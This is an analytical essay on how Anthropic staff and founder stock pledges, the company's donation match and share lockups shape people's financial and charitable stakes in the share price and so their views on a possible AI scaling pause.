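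For staff who care about the work of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, the charitable stake may grow faster than the share price. According to Canelakes, the board may give the fund another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, which would put the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. If the board contributed the full 2% at that point, the fund would own nearly 1.2 billion shares worth about $148 billion. That would be 110% more than the $70 billion at the offer price, after a 50% rise in the share price. A pause that delayed this rise could deprive the fund of new shares as well as reduce the value of those it has.

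### Changing weights and gifts that would have come anyway

The formula treats the altruistic weight as fixed, but the weight changes as a person grows richer. With the logarithmic utility used earlier for the founders, an extra dollar of private wealth is worth half as much to someone whose wealth has doubled. Suppose a new employee with $1 million values an extra dollar for a charity a tenth as much as an extra dollar of their own. If their wealth grows to $10 million and they care about the charity as much as before, an extra dollar of their own is worth a tenth of what it was, so the altruistic weight rises to 1.

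The employee passes the 3-to-1 threshold at $2.5 million and the 1-to-1 threshold at $5 million along the way. A pledge that reduced their interest in the share price when they joined can therefore increase it once the company has made them rich, even though they are no more generous and the pledge's terms are the same. This matters at Anthropic because many people made their pledges when the company was small, and any decision about a pause will come after its shares have multiplied in value.

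Other people's giving has the opposite effect, because the next dollar does less good once donors have funded the best projects. Lewars reports that GiveWell has lowered the standard a grant must meet from eight times its benchmark to six times because more money is available. At that margin, a dollar does a quarter less good than before. For an employee on the earlier terms, a weight of 0.3 would fall by the same proportion to 0.225. Their total interest in the share price would then fall from the equivalent of 110 shares to 95, so the pledge would reduce their stake instead of enlarging it.

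Lewars points out that a fall in AI valuations would cut most of the effective altruism movement's funding at once, and that a donated dollar would be worth most at that moment. A donor who expects this has more reason to fear a large price fall than the formula implies, unless they have moved some of the money they plan to give into other assets. But their own remaining dollars would also be worth more to them, so their altruistic weight might not rise.

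Another problem is that the table compares donors with someone who keeps every share for private use, though some donors would have given a lot of money away without any programme. Suppose an employee on the earlier terms, with a weight of 0.2, would have donated half of 100 shares anyway. Without a match, their stake in the share price would have equalled 60 shares, from the 50 they kept and 50 for charity at a fifth of their value. With the match it is 90. The table's method would count this as a reduction from 100, but the programme has raised this person's stake by half. A match increases the stake of anyone who would have given the same shares anyway, as long as they place some value on what the charity receives.

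The pledge adds no matching shares, so it changes nothing for founders who would have given anyway. Transformer notes that two founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. That is far less than 80% of a founder's equity, so it cannot show what they would have done with the rest. But David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually, partly because there is little else to do with so much money. If that is right, much of the founders' wealth was always likely to go to charity.

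For the same reason, the formula overstates the effect of a pledge by a very generous founder. At a weight of 2, it gives a founder who has pledged 80 of 100 shares an interest of 180, apparently up from 100. But a founder who valued a charity's dollar at twice their own would already have planned to give the shares away, so they would have had an interest of up to 200 before making any promise. A pledge without a match can make such a founder's intentions public, but it does not give them a new reason to want a high share price.

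## The view that pledges change little either way

Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who conceded that pledged money is a source of bias, doubted that their own pledge added much bias, because Anthropic's success would fund the causes they cared about whether or not they gave anything. On this view, an employee who pledges shares still has a stake in the share price, and the pledge adds little to it.

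Thomas argued for this view in the discussion that began when Carlsmith announced the move to Anthropic in November 2025. Other employees had together pledged far more than Thomas could, and Thomas expected their gifts to go to mostly the same causes. Anyone who wants those causes funded therefore already has a reason to want a high share price, even if they own no shares. Thomas estimated that even without equity of their own, they would have had "99% as much" altruistic incentive for Anthropic to succeed, and thought most people reading the discussion were in a similar position.

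### Colleagues' gifts to the same causes

One employee's gift can be small compared with everyone else's. By TechCrunch's estimate, which Canelakes reported, staff pledges and Anthropic's match together come to $76 billion at $95 a share. An employee on the earlier terms who gives $10 million in shares directs $40 million to charity once Anthropic adds the match, or about 0.05% of the total. If all their colleagues supported the same causes, withdrawing this gift would leave those causes almost as dependent on Anthropic's share price as before.

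Colleagues will not all support the same causes. Pollard reports that nonprofits working on problems from global health to animal welfare hope for some of the money, and that nobody yet knows what staff will choose. But Thomas's figure of 99% requires only modest agreement among staff. It would be right for an employee whose favourite cause attracts about 5% of the total, because colleagues would then give that cause about $3.96 billion, and a $40 million gift would be 1% of what it receives.

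The view would be wrong for unusual causes. If colleagues gave only $76 million to such a cause, a thousandth of the total, the employee's $40 million would be about a third of the cause's money from Anthropic staff. The view would also be wrong for most founders. At the offer price, the average founder's pledge is worth $16 billion. If a tenth of the $232 billion that everyone else has committed went to the causes a founder preferred, the founder's pledge would still provide about 40% of what those causes received.

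*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that staff members' giving will converge because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. A reader added that Anthropic attracts people who already held similar beliefs.

### Charitable stakes without shares

If Thomas is right, an employee can refuse all their equity and still keep nearly all of their charitable stake. Adam Scholl's proposal in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* would protect evaluators from losing their own money in a pause. But an evaluator who cared about malaria would still know that a pause could cut funding for malaria programmes by lowering the value of the shares their colleagues had pledged.

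People who have never worked at Anthropic can also have a charitable stake in the company. Members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in it, but a member who cared about malaria would have about as large a charitable stake as the evaluator, as would a government adviser or academic with the same priorities. A judge with no charitable stake would have to be someone whose favourite causes are likely to receive little from Anthropic's donors, such as a person who gives mainly to a local hospital.

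Other funders can shrink this stake. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* points out that governments and foundations without ties to effective altruism have begun to pay for AI safety work. If they gave enough, a fall in Anthropic's share price would harm that work less, so people who care about it would have less reason to fear a pause.

Outsiders with a financial stake also have less power to act on it. Carlsmith, who already owned shares in publicly traded companies that would gain from AI, noted that an influential employee of an AI company can affect the trade-off between safety and the value of its equity much more directly than an outside shareholder can. An academic who hopes for a high share price can bias a paper or a public statement, while an Anthropic evaluator with the same hope may help decide whether the company releases a model.

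### Whether the stake is small or only shared

Unlike a personal fortune, a charitable stake does not shrink for each person when more people share it. If a fall in the share price costs malaria programmes $1 billion, everyone who cares about malaria has reason to regret the loss of the full $1 billion. Thomas's argument therefore suggests that any one pledge adds little to the large stake the donor would have anyway.

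The formula for an employee's interest in the share price can include this larger stake. With p (the fraction pledged), m (the match) and a (the altruistic weight) as before, let G be the number of shares in the grant, and S the number that colleagues' pledges and matches will bring to the same causes. The employee's total interest is then

(1 − p)·G + a·p·(1 + m)·G + a·S

The last term does not contain p, so the pledge changes the total by the same number of shares with or without S. But when S is large, that change is a small part of the total.

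TechCrunch's $76 billion equals 800 million shares at $95 each. The table assumes that 5% of these, or 40 million shares, go to causes the employee values. The employee was granted 100,000 shares on the earlier terms and either keeps them all or pledges half. As in the earlier table, the employee's interest is measured as the equivalent number of shares held for private use.

| Altruistic weight | Interest with no pledge | Interest with half pledged | Change |
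|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50,000 | −50% |
| 0.001 | 140,000 | 90,200 | −36% |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 452,000 | −10% |
| 0.1 | 4,100,000 | 4,070,000 | −0.7% |
| 1 | 40,100,000 | 40,250,000 | +0.4% |

A pledge still greatly changes the interest in the share price of someone who cares almost nothing about charity. It hardly changes that of someone who gives charity a weight of 0.1, but only because their interest is already 41 times what it would be if they cared about their own shares alone. Thomas's argument is therefore a good reason to think that one pledge does little harm, but not that a generous employee has little to lose from a pause.

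These numbers hold only if the employee values a dollar given by a colleague as much as a dollar they give themselves. Someone who cares only about how many children survive malaria should value the two equally, provided both do the same good. But many donors also enjoy giving, a motive economists call warm glow, or want to choose the recipients. Suppose the employee with a weight of 0.1 cared only a hundredth as much about colleagues' gifts as about their own. Pledging would then reduce their interest from 140,000 shares to 110,000, or by 21%.

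Thomas's argument also considers only one employee at a time. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 staff take part in the programme, so an average participant accounts for roughly 0.04% of the $76 billion. Nearly all of them could correctly say that their own pledge hardly matters, but together their pledges and the match make up the whole sum. The argument can help an employee decide whether refusing equity is worthwhile, but it can't settle whether Anthropic was wise to offer the match.

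### Larger pressures than equity

Thomas also doubted that the value of their equity had much influence on their decisions. Pledging half of it had been an easy choice, and they did not remember their personal wealth being a major factor. They argued that decisions about Anthropic as a whole involve far more good or harm for each dollar of their own at stake, so their wealth should influence those decisions even less than it influenced the pledge.

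The earlier assumptions show how large the difference could be. With a 3-to-1 match and a charity that saves a life for $5,000, a donor saves one life for every $1,250 they give up. If a pause halves the share price from $83 and lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, an employee who has kept 50,000 shares loses about $2.1 million. The lower risk saves 83 million lives on average. Subtracting the 25 million that charities might have saved with the lost donations leaves 58 million, or about 28 lives for each dollar the employee loses.

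Few people who believed those numbers would oppose the pause to protect $2.1 million. But the comparison favors opposing it if the pause lowers the risk by less than the 0.3 points worked out earlier. The large ratio is therefore a much better safeguard against knowingly selfish choices than against a biased estimate of how much the pause lowers the risk.

Thomas also cited their own tax affairs as evidence. They thought someone whose actions depended heavily on the value of their equity would put much more effort into reducing the tax on it than they did. This is reasonable evidence that Thomas is not preoccupied with money, but someone who skips hours of tedious tax planning could still lean towards a convenient conclusion, since that takes no effort. Another Anthropic employee in the discussion reported spending a lot of time that year on tax and donation planning, including helping colleagues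 with theirs. By Thomas's test, the value of equity may influence some staff considerably, even when they want it for charity. Thomas acknowledged that others might differ a lot from them.

Thomas believed that a person's social and professional surroundings distort their judgement far more than equity does. They guessed that just choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times the effect of equity on how someone thinks about these questions. They also listed other pressures on themselves, such as having a stable, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings or accidentally say something wrong, and being among the people who know what is going on.

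Before joining, Carlsmith similarly worried that an AI company might be an echo chamber, and that people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they readily absorb the beliefs around them. Carlsmith had already published many of their main views on AI and planned to keep in touch with people who saw the subject differently, but would not promise never to move closer to colleagues' opinions, since those colleagues might be right.

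One participant accepted that friends and colleagues may compromise a person's judgement more than equity does, but concluded that staff should both refuse equity and have an explicit plan for resisting social pressure. This is the better inference if the two biases add up. An employee who wants to keep both their shares and their friends has two reasons to favour the same conclusion. A company can also change how it pays people much more easily than whom they trust.

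The two pressures are also hard to separate, because most of an employee's colleagues own shares too. If equity makes each of them slightly more optimistic about safety, someone who refuses it will still work with colleagues it has made more optimistic. Removing one person's equity might therefore have much less effect than paying everyone in cash, which could have a large one.

The views of people inside Anthropic do not settle which pressure is stronger. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025), one commenter guessed that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan put the risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) about five times lower than the commenter did. The commenter thought the company's alignment researchers were typically closer to the commenter's own view. If this is right, owning equity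 does not force people to think the risk is low. But the founders own far more equity than the researchers, so financial bias could have produced the same pattern.

Before Thomas, Holden Karnofsky had pointed to a different tie, his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, to argue that giving up equity would change little. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) announced his move from Open Philanthropy to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, to work on AI risk. Scholl replied that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money in an AI pause. Karnofsky answered that Amodei did not plan to divest fully, partly because the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought divesting would hardly reduce the conflict of interest, since nobody married to a company's president could claim to be impartial about it.

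Karnofsky was probably right that outsiders would remain suspicious. But selling or donating billions of dollars in shares would reduce a household's large personal stake, even if the marriage kept its influence. Someone with several conflicts of interest could use Karnofsky's reasoning to keep all of them, by pointing each time to the ones that would remain.

### Whether people would notice the bias

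Thomas had argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost the company money, and had not noticed the value of their equity affecting them "basically at all". Thomas was not sure they had ever thought about it while making those arguments. Another participant replied that people do not notice everything that influences their decisions, so not consciously thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect.

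Thomas agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders should find it fairly plausible, which was why they had also given other reasons. They said they were biased in many ways, but felt "quite sure" that only a tiny fraction of that bias came from the possible fall in the value of their equity. They did not expect readers to take their word for it.

Thomas's memory is fairly good evidence that they did not deliberately weigh their savings against a proposal, but much weaker evidence about whether those savings influenced which dangers seemed serious enough to raise. An employee could argue sincerely for ten expensive precautions and never notice that they had dismissed an eleventh too quickly. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes the same difficulty with beliefs that staff absorb from their company. The change feels like learning to the employee, even if an outsider may think their views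 have narrowed. Experiments that compare people with and without a stake can detect a bias that the people themselves would miss.

Thomas's costly proposals are better evidence than his memory of making them, because colleagues can see what someone argued for and what it would have cost. But even colleagues cannot easily tell what that person would have proposed without any equity.

People's reports of their own motives are even less reliable when a job depends on the answer. According to Axios, one person who was asked Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero described the exchange on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their employers. They wrote that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer had not seemed to like this. Some candidates pay for help preparing for Anthropic's interviews, and anyone who has read that post can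 give a different answer, whatever they feel about the money.

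## Whether the pledges bind the people who made them

It is easier to find out whether donors are free to keep the shares they have pledged than how they feel about money, which an interviewer cannot check. A founder who can cancel a pledge without legal penalty still owns every share and keeps their full personal stake, because a fall in the price reduces wealth they could have kept. The charitable stake depends less on the law, since a founder who fully intends to give has reason to care about what charities would lose, with or without a contract.

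The formula for a donor's interest in the share price can allow for broken promises. Let q be the probability that the donor keeps the pledge, with p (the fraction pledged), m (the match) and a (the altruistic weight) as before. For each share, the expected interest is

(1 − q·p) + a·q·p·(1 + m)

The table applies this to a founder with 100 shares who has pledged 80 and gets no match.

| Probability of keeping the pledge | Expected shares kept | Expected shares for charity | Interest, a = 0.1 | Interest, a = 0.5 |
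|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 80 | 28 | 60 |
| 90% | 28 | 72 | 35 | 64 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 64 | 80 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The founder and an outside journalist may disagree about q, the probability that the founder will give. A founder who is certain of giving has the incentives in the top row, even if the journalist puts that probability at 50% or less. Making the pledge binding would change the journalist's estimate much more than the founder's incentives.

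A founder who is certain they will keep a pledge might still reconsider if scaling pauses. Suppose a founder with $20 billion in shares has promised 80% of them and thinks of the other $4 billion as their own. If a pause halves the share price, keeping the promise would leave them with $2 billion. A revocable pledge would let them protect their $4 billion by giving 60% instead, which would leave charities with $6 billion rather than $8 billion.

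A non-binding pledge also protects a founder who cares only about their first $1 billion. A completed gift would leave that founder more exposed to a collapse in the share price. If shares worth $20 billion fell by 90%, a founder who had only promised them could keep $1 billion of the remaining $2 billion and lose nothing they care about.

### The legal force of each arrangement

Canelakes reported that Anthropic's S-1 filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Dina (2026) checked the filing and also reported, in *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*, that the pledge is not legally binding. The founders can therefore reduce, postpone or drop their pledges.

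The founders have set no date for their giving, so it would be hard to say when one of them had broken the promise. A founder who had given nothing by 2040 could still intend to give everything. This weakens the pressure of publicity, which works best when a donor misses a deadline.

Anthropic was more specific about a smaller pledge of its own. In November 2026, it promised nonprofits in the Bay Area $50 million over the period to the end of 2027, which it is giving through a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation runs. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 has already gone to a food bank and three other recipients.

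Staff who use the match have committed themselves more firmly than the founders. Drake Thomas described their own pledge of half their equity as legally binding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the donation-matching terms are among the 14 material contracts (those important enough for investors to see) that Anthropic filed with its S-1.

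Even a binding pledge is weaker than a completed gift. The employee owns the shares until the transfer, and if they refuse to hand them over, someone has to enforce the pledge. A charity the employee has not yet chosen can hardly sue. Anthropic could have a financial reason not to enforce the pledge, because if it matches only the shares that employees actually give, it keeps three shares for each one withheld under the earlier terms. It would also have reasons to enforce it, such as fairness to employees who honored their pledges. Vesting also limits pledges, since an employee cannot give away shares they forfeit by leaving.

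No outside charity owns the Public Benefit Fund's shares. A later board could change the fund's purpose unless the governance rules Anthropic has promised prevent it. The table compares these arrangements with two completed transfers.

| Arrangement | What holds the donor to it | Who owns the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | Their word and reputation | The founders |
| Staff pledge with a match | A legally binding pledge, by Thomas's account | The employee, until the transfer |
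| Shares in a donor-advised fund | The gift is complete | The charity that runs the fund |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's public commitments | A company that Anthropic wholly owns |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | The transfer is complete | A nonprofit |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | The transfer is complete | The foundation |

### When American courts enforce a promise to charity

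Under American law, a promise to make a gift does not usually bind the person who makes it. A contract requires consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange, and a donor normally gets nothing for a gift. Courts make exceptions for charities mainly when the donor received something in return, such as their name on a building, or when the charity relied on the promise to its detriment, for example by hiring builders.

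A well-known New York case shows how little a court may require to enforce a pledge. Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early, which the college set aside for scholarships, and later withdrew her promise to pay the rest. In 1927, New York's highest court ordered her estate to pay it. The court reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to maintain a fund in her name, and that this duty was consideration.

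In 1989, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to a synagogue against his estate. The congregation had included the money in its budget for a library, but the court found that it had given nothing in return and had only hoped to receive the money.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, recommends enforcing a promise to a charity without proof that the charity relied on it. Iowa's courts have adopted this rule, but most states have not.

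The founders' pledge would be difficult to enforce under any of these rules. The founders have promised money to philanthropic causes in general, so no particular charity can show that a founder promised it anything. A charity that hired staff in the hope of a gift would be in much the same position as the synagogue. Its claim would be even weaker because Anthropic has said that the pledges are revocable, and nobody who had read that statement could reasonably treat the money as certain.

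A founder could make a pledge binding by signing an agreement with a named charity, if the charity promised something in return or began work relying on the agreement.

### The record of the Giving Pledge

The best-known promise of this kind is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. The pledge is voluntary, and the organisation behind it does not track what signers give. People who doubt that Anthropic's founders will keep their own pledges sometimes say that only 36% of the original Giving Pledge signers who have died met the commitment.

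Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) calculated that figure in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the Institute for Policy Studies. They pieced together signers' giving from public announcements and press reports, counting each couple or family that signed together as one signer. For each signer who had died, they divided charitable gifts, including bequests, by the sum of those gifts and the signer's final net worth. Someone who gave away $3 billion in their lifetime and left $2 billion to their children would score 60%.

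Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight (36%) reached 50%. Only one, the duty-free shopping magnate Chuck Feeney, gave away his whole fortune, about $8 billion, while alive. Only 14 of the 22 signed in 2010, so the usual description of the group is slightly wrong.

The figure is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. Collins and colleagues count 13 signers who fell short, although if eight of the 22 kept their pledges, 14 did not. They also note that some of the estates are still unsettled. They put the combined wealth of all 22 at $43.4 billion but that of the 14 original signers among them at $59 billion, which is impossible if both totals measure wealth in the same way. Even with perfect data, the sample would be small. If the 22 were a random sample of all signers, the true share who keep their pledges could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 57%.

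The formula can also make early donors look less generous than they were. Suppose one of Anthropic's founders gave away 80 of 100 shares at the $83 offer price, and the price then quadrupled. The gift was worth $6,640 when they made it, and the 20 shares they kept would now also be worth $6,640. The formula would give the founder a score of 50%, even though they gave away 80% of their shares.

The institute's politics might also make readers cautious. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential* describes it as a progressive think tank, and eJewishPhilanthropy's *Survey Says* notes that it generally criticizes the government policies that have allowed people to become so rich. Its politics give readers more reason to question its recommendations, which include higher taxes on wealth, than its count of signers, because its authors have published their data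 for others to check. Chuck Collins, one of those authors, told the Chronicle that the Giving Pledge should not shut down.

Signers who are still alive have not broken their promise, since they have until death to keep it. But Collins and colleagues found that, of the original American signers still living, only Laura and John Arnold had given away more than half their wealth, with an estimated $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. Thirty-two of the original signers are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. According to the report, progress has been slow because many signers' fortunes have grown faster than they have given them away.

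Anthropic's founders should find it easier to keep pace with a rising share price, because they have promised a fraction of their shares. Eighty percent of a founder's holding is the same number of shares at any price, and a single transfer could complete the pledge. But each rise in the price increases what they would gain by changing their minds.

A more comfortable life is unlikely to tempt most of these donors to break their pledges. In *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), Buffett promised more than 99% of his wealth and said his family would "give up nothing we need or want" by keeping the promise. A donor may still want to leave a fortune to their children, finance a new company or postpone choosing among charities, and any of these could explain an unpaid pledge.

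Donors can also give without a pledge. The investor George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge but has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune, as Lake (2026) reported in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*. Knowing whether someone has signed a pledge may therefore be of little help in predicting whether they will give.

Setting q to 36% in the formula would leave a founder with an expected 71 of every 100 shares instead of 20. This figure is a poor estimate for any particular founder, because the Giving Pledge's signers are mostly older people with different histories of giving. It is mainly useful as a warning against treating a public promise as equivalent to a gift.

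### Proposals to bind the founders

Some supporters of effective altruism have proposed asking Anthropic's founders to make their pledges legally binding. They argue that even people who begin with strong moral motives find it hard to keep promises of this size. One supporter suggested that donors could at least write the commitment into their wills when they sign a pledge.

A will would protect charities if a founder died before donating. But the founder could rewrite it at any time, so it would not remove their personal stake while they were alive and making decisions about a pause. The same supporter thought some donors' finances and intentions were too complicated for a binding contract, and that even binding pledges would probably be reversible in practice.

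People who know the founders' history disagree about how much the founders need to be bound to their pledges. One sceptic offered an even-money bet that Dario Amodei would report giving less than $1 billion by June 2027. Another person replied that Amodei had given $10,000 to charity as a graduate student, probably much more than a tenth of a student's income, and that Daniela Amodei was active on GiveWell's board. The sceptic's view changed only slightly, because so few people keep such promises.

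The bet may be a poor measure of the founders' sincerity. They might reasonably wait to see which problems AI creates before deciding where to give, and a lockup prevents them from giving away most of their shares for now.

Any binding pledge would have to be in shares, not a fixed sum, to weaken a founder's financial stake in scaling. For example, a founder might have about 241 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price. If they owe charities 80% of the shares, the charities bear 80% of the loss from any fall in the price. If they instead owe charities a fixed $16 billion, the founder bears the whole loss. A $10 fall in the share price would then cost them $2.4 billion, more than half of the $4 billion they had expected to keep, and a 20% fall would cost them all of it.

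| Form of the founder's promise | Founder's loss from a $10 fall | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable, and the founder withdraws it | $2.4 billion | Nothing, since they no longer expect a gift |
| Binding, 80% of the shares | $480 million | $1.9 billion |
| Binding, fixed sum of $16 billion | $2.4 billion | Nothing |

A pledge fixed in dollars would remove a donor's charitable stake in the share price and leave the personal stake intact. It would suit someone who worries mainly that donors will defend their charities' money, but it would make a founder's own fortune far more vulnerable to a fall in that price.

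Making a pledge of shares binding does most to reduce a founder's stake when the founder cares little about charity. If a founder with an altruistic weight of 0.1 would otherwise have an even chance of honoring the pledge, binding it would reduce their interest from 64 shares to 28. For a founder with a weight of 1, it would make no difference.

A binding pledge can also leave a donor doubting, as Thomas did, whether the money is going to the best use. A founder could limit this problem by transferring shares to a foundation or donor-advised fund, which would rule out private use of the money but leave the choice of causes open.

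### Votes after the money is gone

Even if their pledges are binding, the founders can give away nearly all of their wealth without giving up control. As Sataua explained, each needs to keep only 2% of the shares they held at the listing to have a say over the Founder LLC's special share, which carries 50.1% of general votes.

For the average founder, 2% is about 4.8 million shares, worth $400 million at the offer price. If all seven cut their holdings to this minimum, they would together own about 34 million shares, or 0.2% of the company, and still control the special share. Under the rule, a founder who wants a say through the Founder LLC can never reduce their personal stake to zero. At the minimum, a $10 fall in the share price would still cost the average founder $48 million.

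The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board limits the founders' control. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company while they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. In his view, the trust takes over only once enough founders have left.

Anthropic will issue a separate class of stock, Class E, to staff other than the founders. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so they give staff some say without adding to their financial stake. Rijo found that employees lose the shares if they go to work for a competitor.

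Charitable gifts can also move votes towards the chief executive. Dario Amodei holds two irrevocable proxies over the shares of two charitable shareholders, so he can vote those shares and the owners cannot withdraw his permission. Dina describes these as shares that others give to two charity funds. They appear to be the 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds that the S-1 lists under Amodei's name. If so, other people may have donated them, and they are not evidence that Amodei has started to fulfil his own pledge.

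These proxies add little to Amodei's power at present, since 4.6 million shares are less than 0.03% of the company. If the proxies also cover later gifts, and staff send all their pledged shares to the same two funds, he would vote 1% to 3% of the company's shares. That is still small compared with the special share, but an employee who donates through these funds may be giving their vote to the person whose decisions they might one day want to oppose.

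The 2% rule applies whether a founder gives the other shares away or sells them. A founder could therefore oppose slowing down, withdraw the pledge after the share price rose, sell 98% of their shares and keep the money. They would have the same place in the Founder LLC as a founder who had donated those shares.

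## How long donated shares stay tied to the company's share price

An employee who donates shares passes the risk of a fall in their price to the charity, which bears it until it sells them. While a charity holds donated Anthropic shares, for example, a lower price reduces what the donor's causes will receive. Once it has sold them for cash, the stock could lose half its value without reducing what those causes receive from that gift.

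The formula for a donor's interest in the share price can include these sales. Let s be the fraction of the donated shares, including the match, that charities have already sold. With p (the fraction pledged), m (the match) and a (the altruistic weight) as before, the interest for each share in the grant is

(1 − p) + a·p·(1 + m)·(1 − s)

The table applies this to an employee on the earlier terms who was granted 100 shares and pledged half of them, so 200 shares go to charity.

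| Donated shares already sold | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 150 | 250 |
| Half | 60 | 100 | 150 |
| Three quarters | 55 | 75 | 100 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An employee who values a charity's dollar as much as their own has a larger stake in the share price than a colleague who pledged nothing, until charities have sold three quarters of the donated shares. Once charities have sold all of them, the employee's only remaining stake is the 50 shares they kept, however generous they are. People who disagree about whether giving removes the stake may therefore both be right, at different dates.

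### One share from grant to sale

The next table follows a single share from that grant, together with the three shares that Anthropic adds to it.

| Stage | Owner | Who can decide to sell | Cost of a $10 fall in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted, not yet vested | Anthropic | Nobody | $10 to the employee, if they stay long enough |
| Vested, not pledged | The employee | The employee, in a tender offer or after the lockup | $10 to the employee |
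| Pledged | The employee (Anthropic holds the match) | Nobody, if the employee keeps the pledge | $40 to charities |
| In a donor-advised fund | The charity that runs the fund | That charity, usually on the donor's advice | $40 to charities |
| Sold, cash still in the fund | The charity that runs the fund | – | Nothing |
| Cash granted to a working charity | The working charity | – | Nothing |

The last step does not change the donor's exposure. A fund could sell the four shares in June 2027 and keep the cash for twenty years, and a fall in Anthropic's share price in 2030 would not affect that cash. If the fund instead passed the shares to a working charity unsold, the charity would bear the risk.

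The donation's exposure to AI also depends on what the fund buys after selling the shares. If it buys an index fund of large American companies, a good part of the money goes into Nvidia, Microsoft and other firms whose value depends on AI. The donor's causes would then lose little from a pause at Anthropic alone, but could still lose money if the whole industry paused. Holding cash or government bonds instead would remove most of that risk.

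The charity has the legal right to decide on a sale, and for tax reasons the donor should not arrange one before giving the shares. If a donor agrees a sale with a buyer and donates the shares just before it closes, the tax authorities can treat the donor as the seller and tax the gain. The charities that run these funds usually follow the donor's advice, though, and many sell publicly traded shares soon after receiving them.

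### The earliest dates for selling

Most holders of Anthropic stock face a lockup of up to 180 days, according to Canelakes. It will end by about 17 May 2027, counting from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, but could end sooner once Anthropic has published its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027 or some time after the third-quarter results, whichever is earlier. Some of their shares may be released after about 180 days.

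Companies usually publish results three to six weeks after a quarter ends, so the early releases would probably bring these dates forward by only weeks. Until then, an employee who worries that pledged shares are biasing their judgement can do little about it, because the lockup bars them from selling or giving away most of their shares.

The dates also give donors a reason to care when a pause happens. A pause in January 2027 would reduce the value of nearly every share that staff have promised to charity, while a pause two years later would not affect the shares that charities had sold by then. A donor who sincerely supports slowing down could still find reasons to delay a pause until charities had sold more of their shares.

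Even after the lockups end, charities cannot all sell at once without pushing the price down. By TechCrunch's estimate, staff pledges and the match come to about 800 million shares, compared with 980 million in the whole public offering. The founders have pledged another 1.35 billion. At about the same time, staff will become free to sell the shares they kept, often to pay for houses or taxes. A fund that wants a good price for a large holding may therefore spread its sales over months or years, and the money for its donors' causes would depend on the share price until the sales are finished.

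### No deadline for paying out

Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, but private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that holds only one company's shares must sell or give away some of them to meet this requirement, while a foundation with other assets can use those instead.

People who follow these donors disagree about how quickly they will give. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, told Pollard that he expects the younger generation in AI to give sooner than earlier donors did, because they can already see what AI is doing. Daffy makes its money from donor-advised funds, so Nash has a reason to be hopeful. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also expects AI donors to feel more urgency, but thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance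 Philanthropy, a nonprofit that connects funders with scientific projects, pointed out that spending charitable money well is hard. That is a good reason to make grants slowly, but a fund can still sell its shares quickly and hold the cash while its donor looks for good projects.

Before the listing, some donors apparently wanted to sell faster than the rules allowed. Funds that already held Anthropic shares could sell them only when the company organised a sale. In the February 2026 tender offer, staff reportedly sold about $5 billion of their own shares, with each person limited to $10 million before tax. Their donor-advised funds reportedly sold only $250 million in total, because either Anthropic or the fund provider had capped their sales at that amount. These figures come from an informal estimate based partly on private information.

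If the estimate is right, donors tried to sell more of the shares they had already given away, but the cap stopped them and left their causes exposed to the share price. Many staff chose to keep their own shares in 2026 when buyers wanted more, but the shares in their funds may have stayed unsold because of the cap. An unsold donation therefore does not show that the donor wanted to keep betting on Anthropic.

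### Tax reasons to hold shares until the gift

A donor could protect their causes from a fall in the share price by selling pledged shares as soon as the lockup ended and donating the cash later, but American tax law makes this expensive. Sellers who have held their shares for more than a year owe federal tax of up to 23.8% on the gain (a 20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income). California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, adds up to 13.3%.

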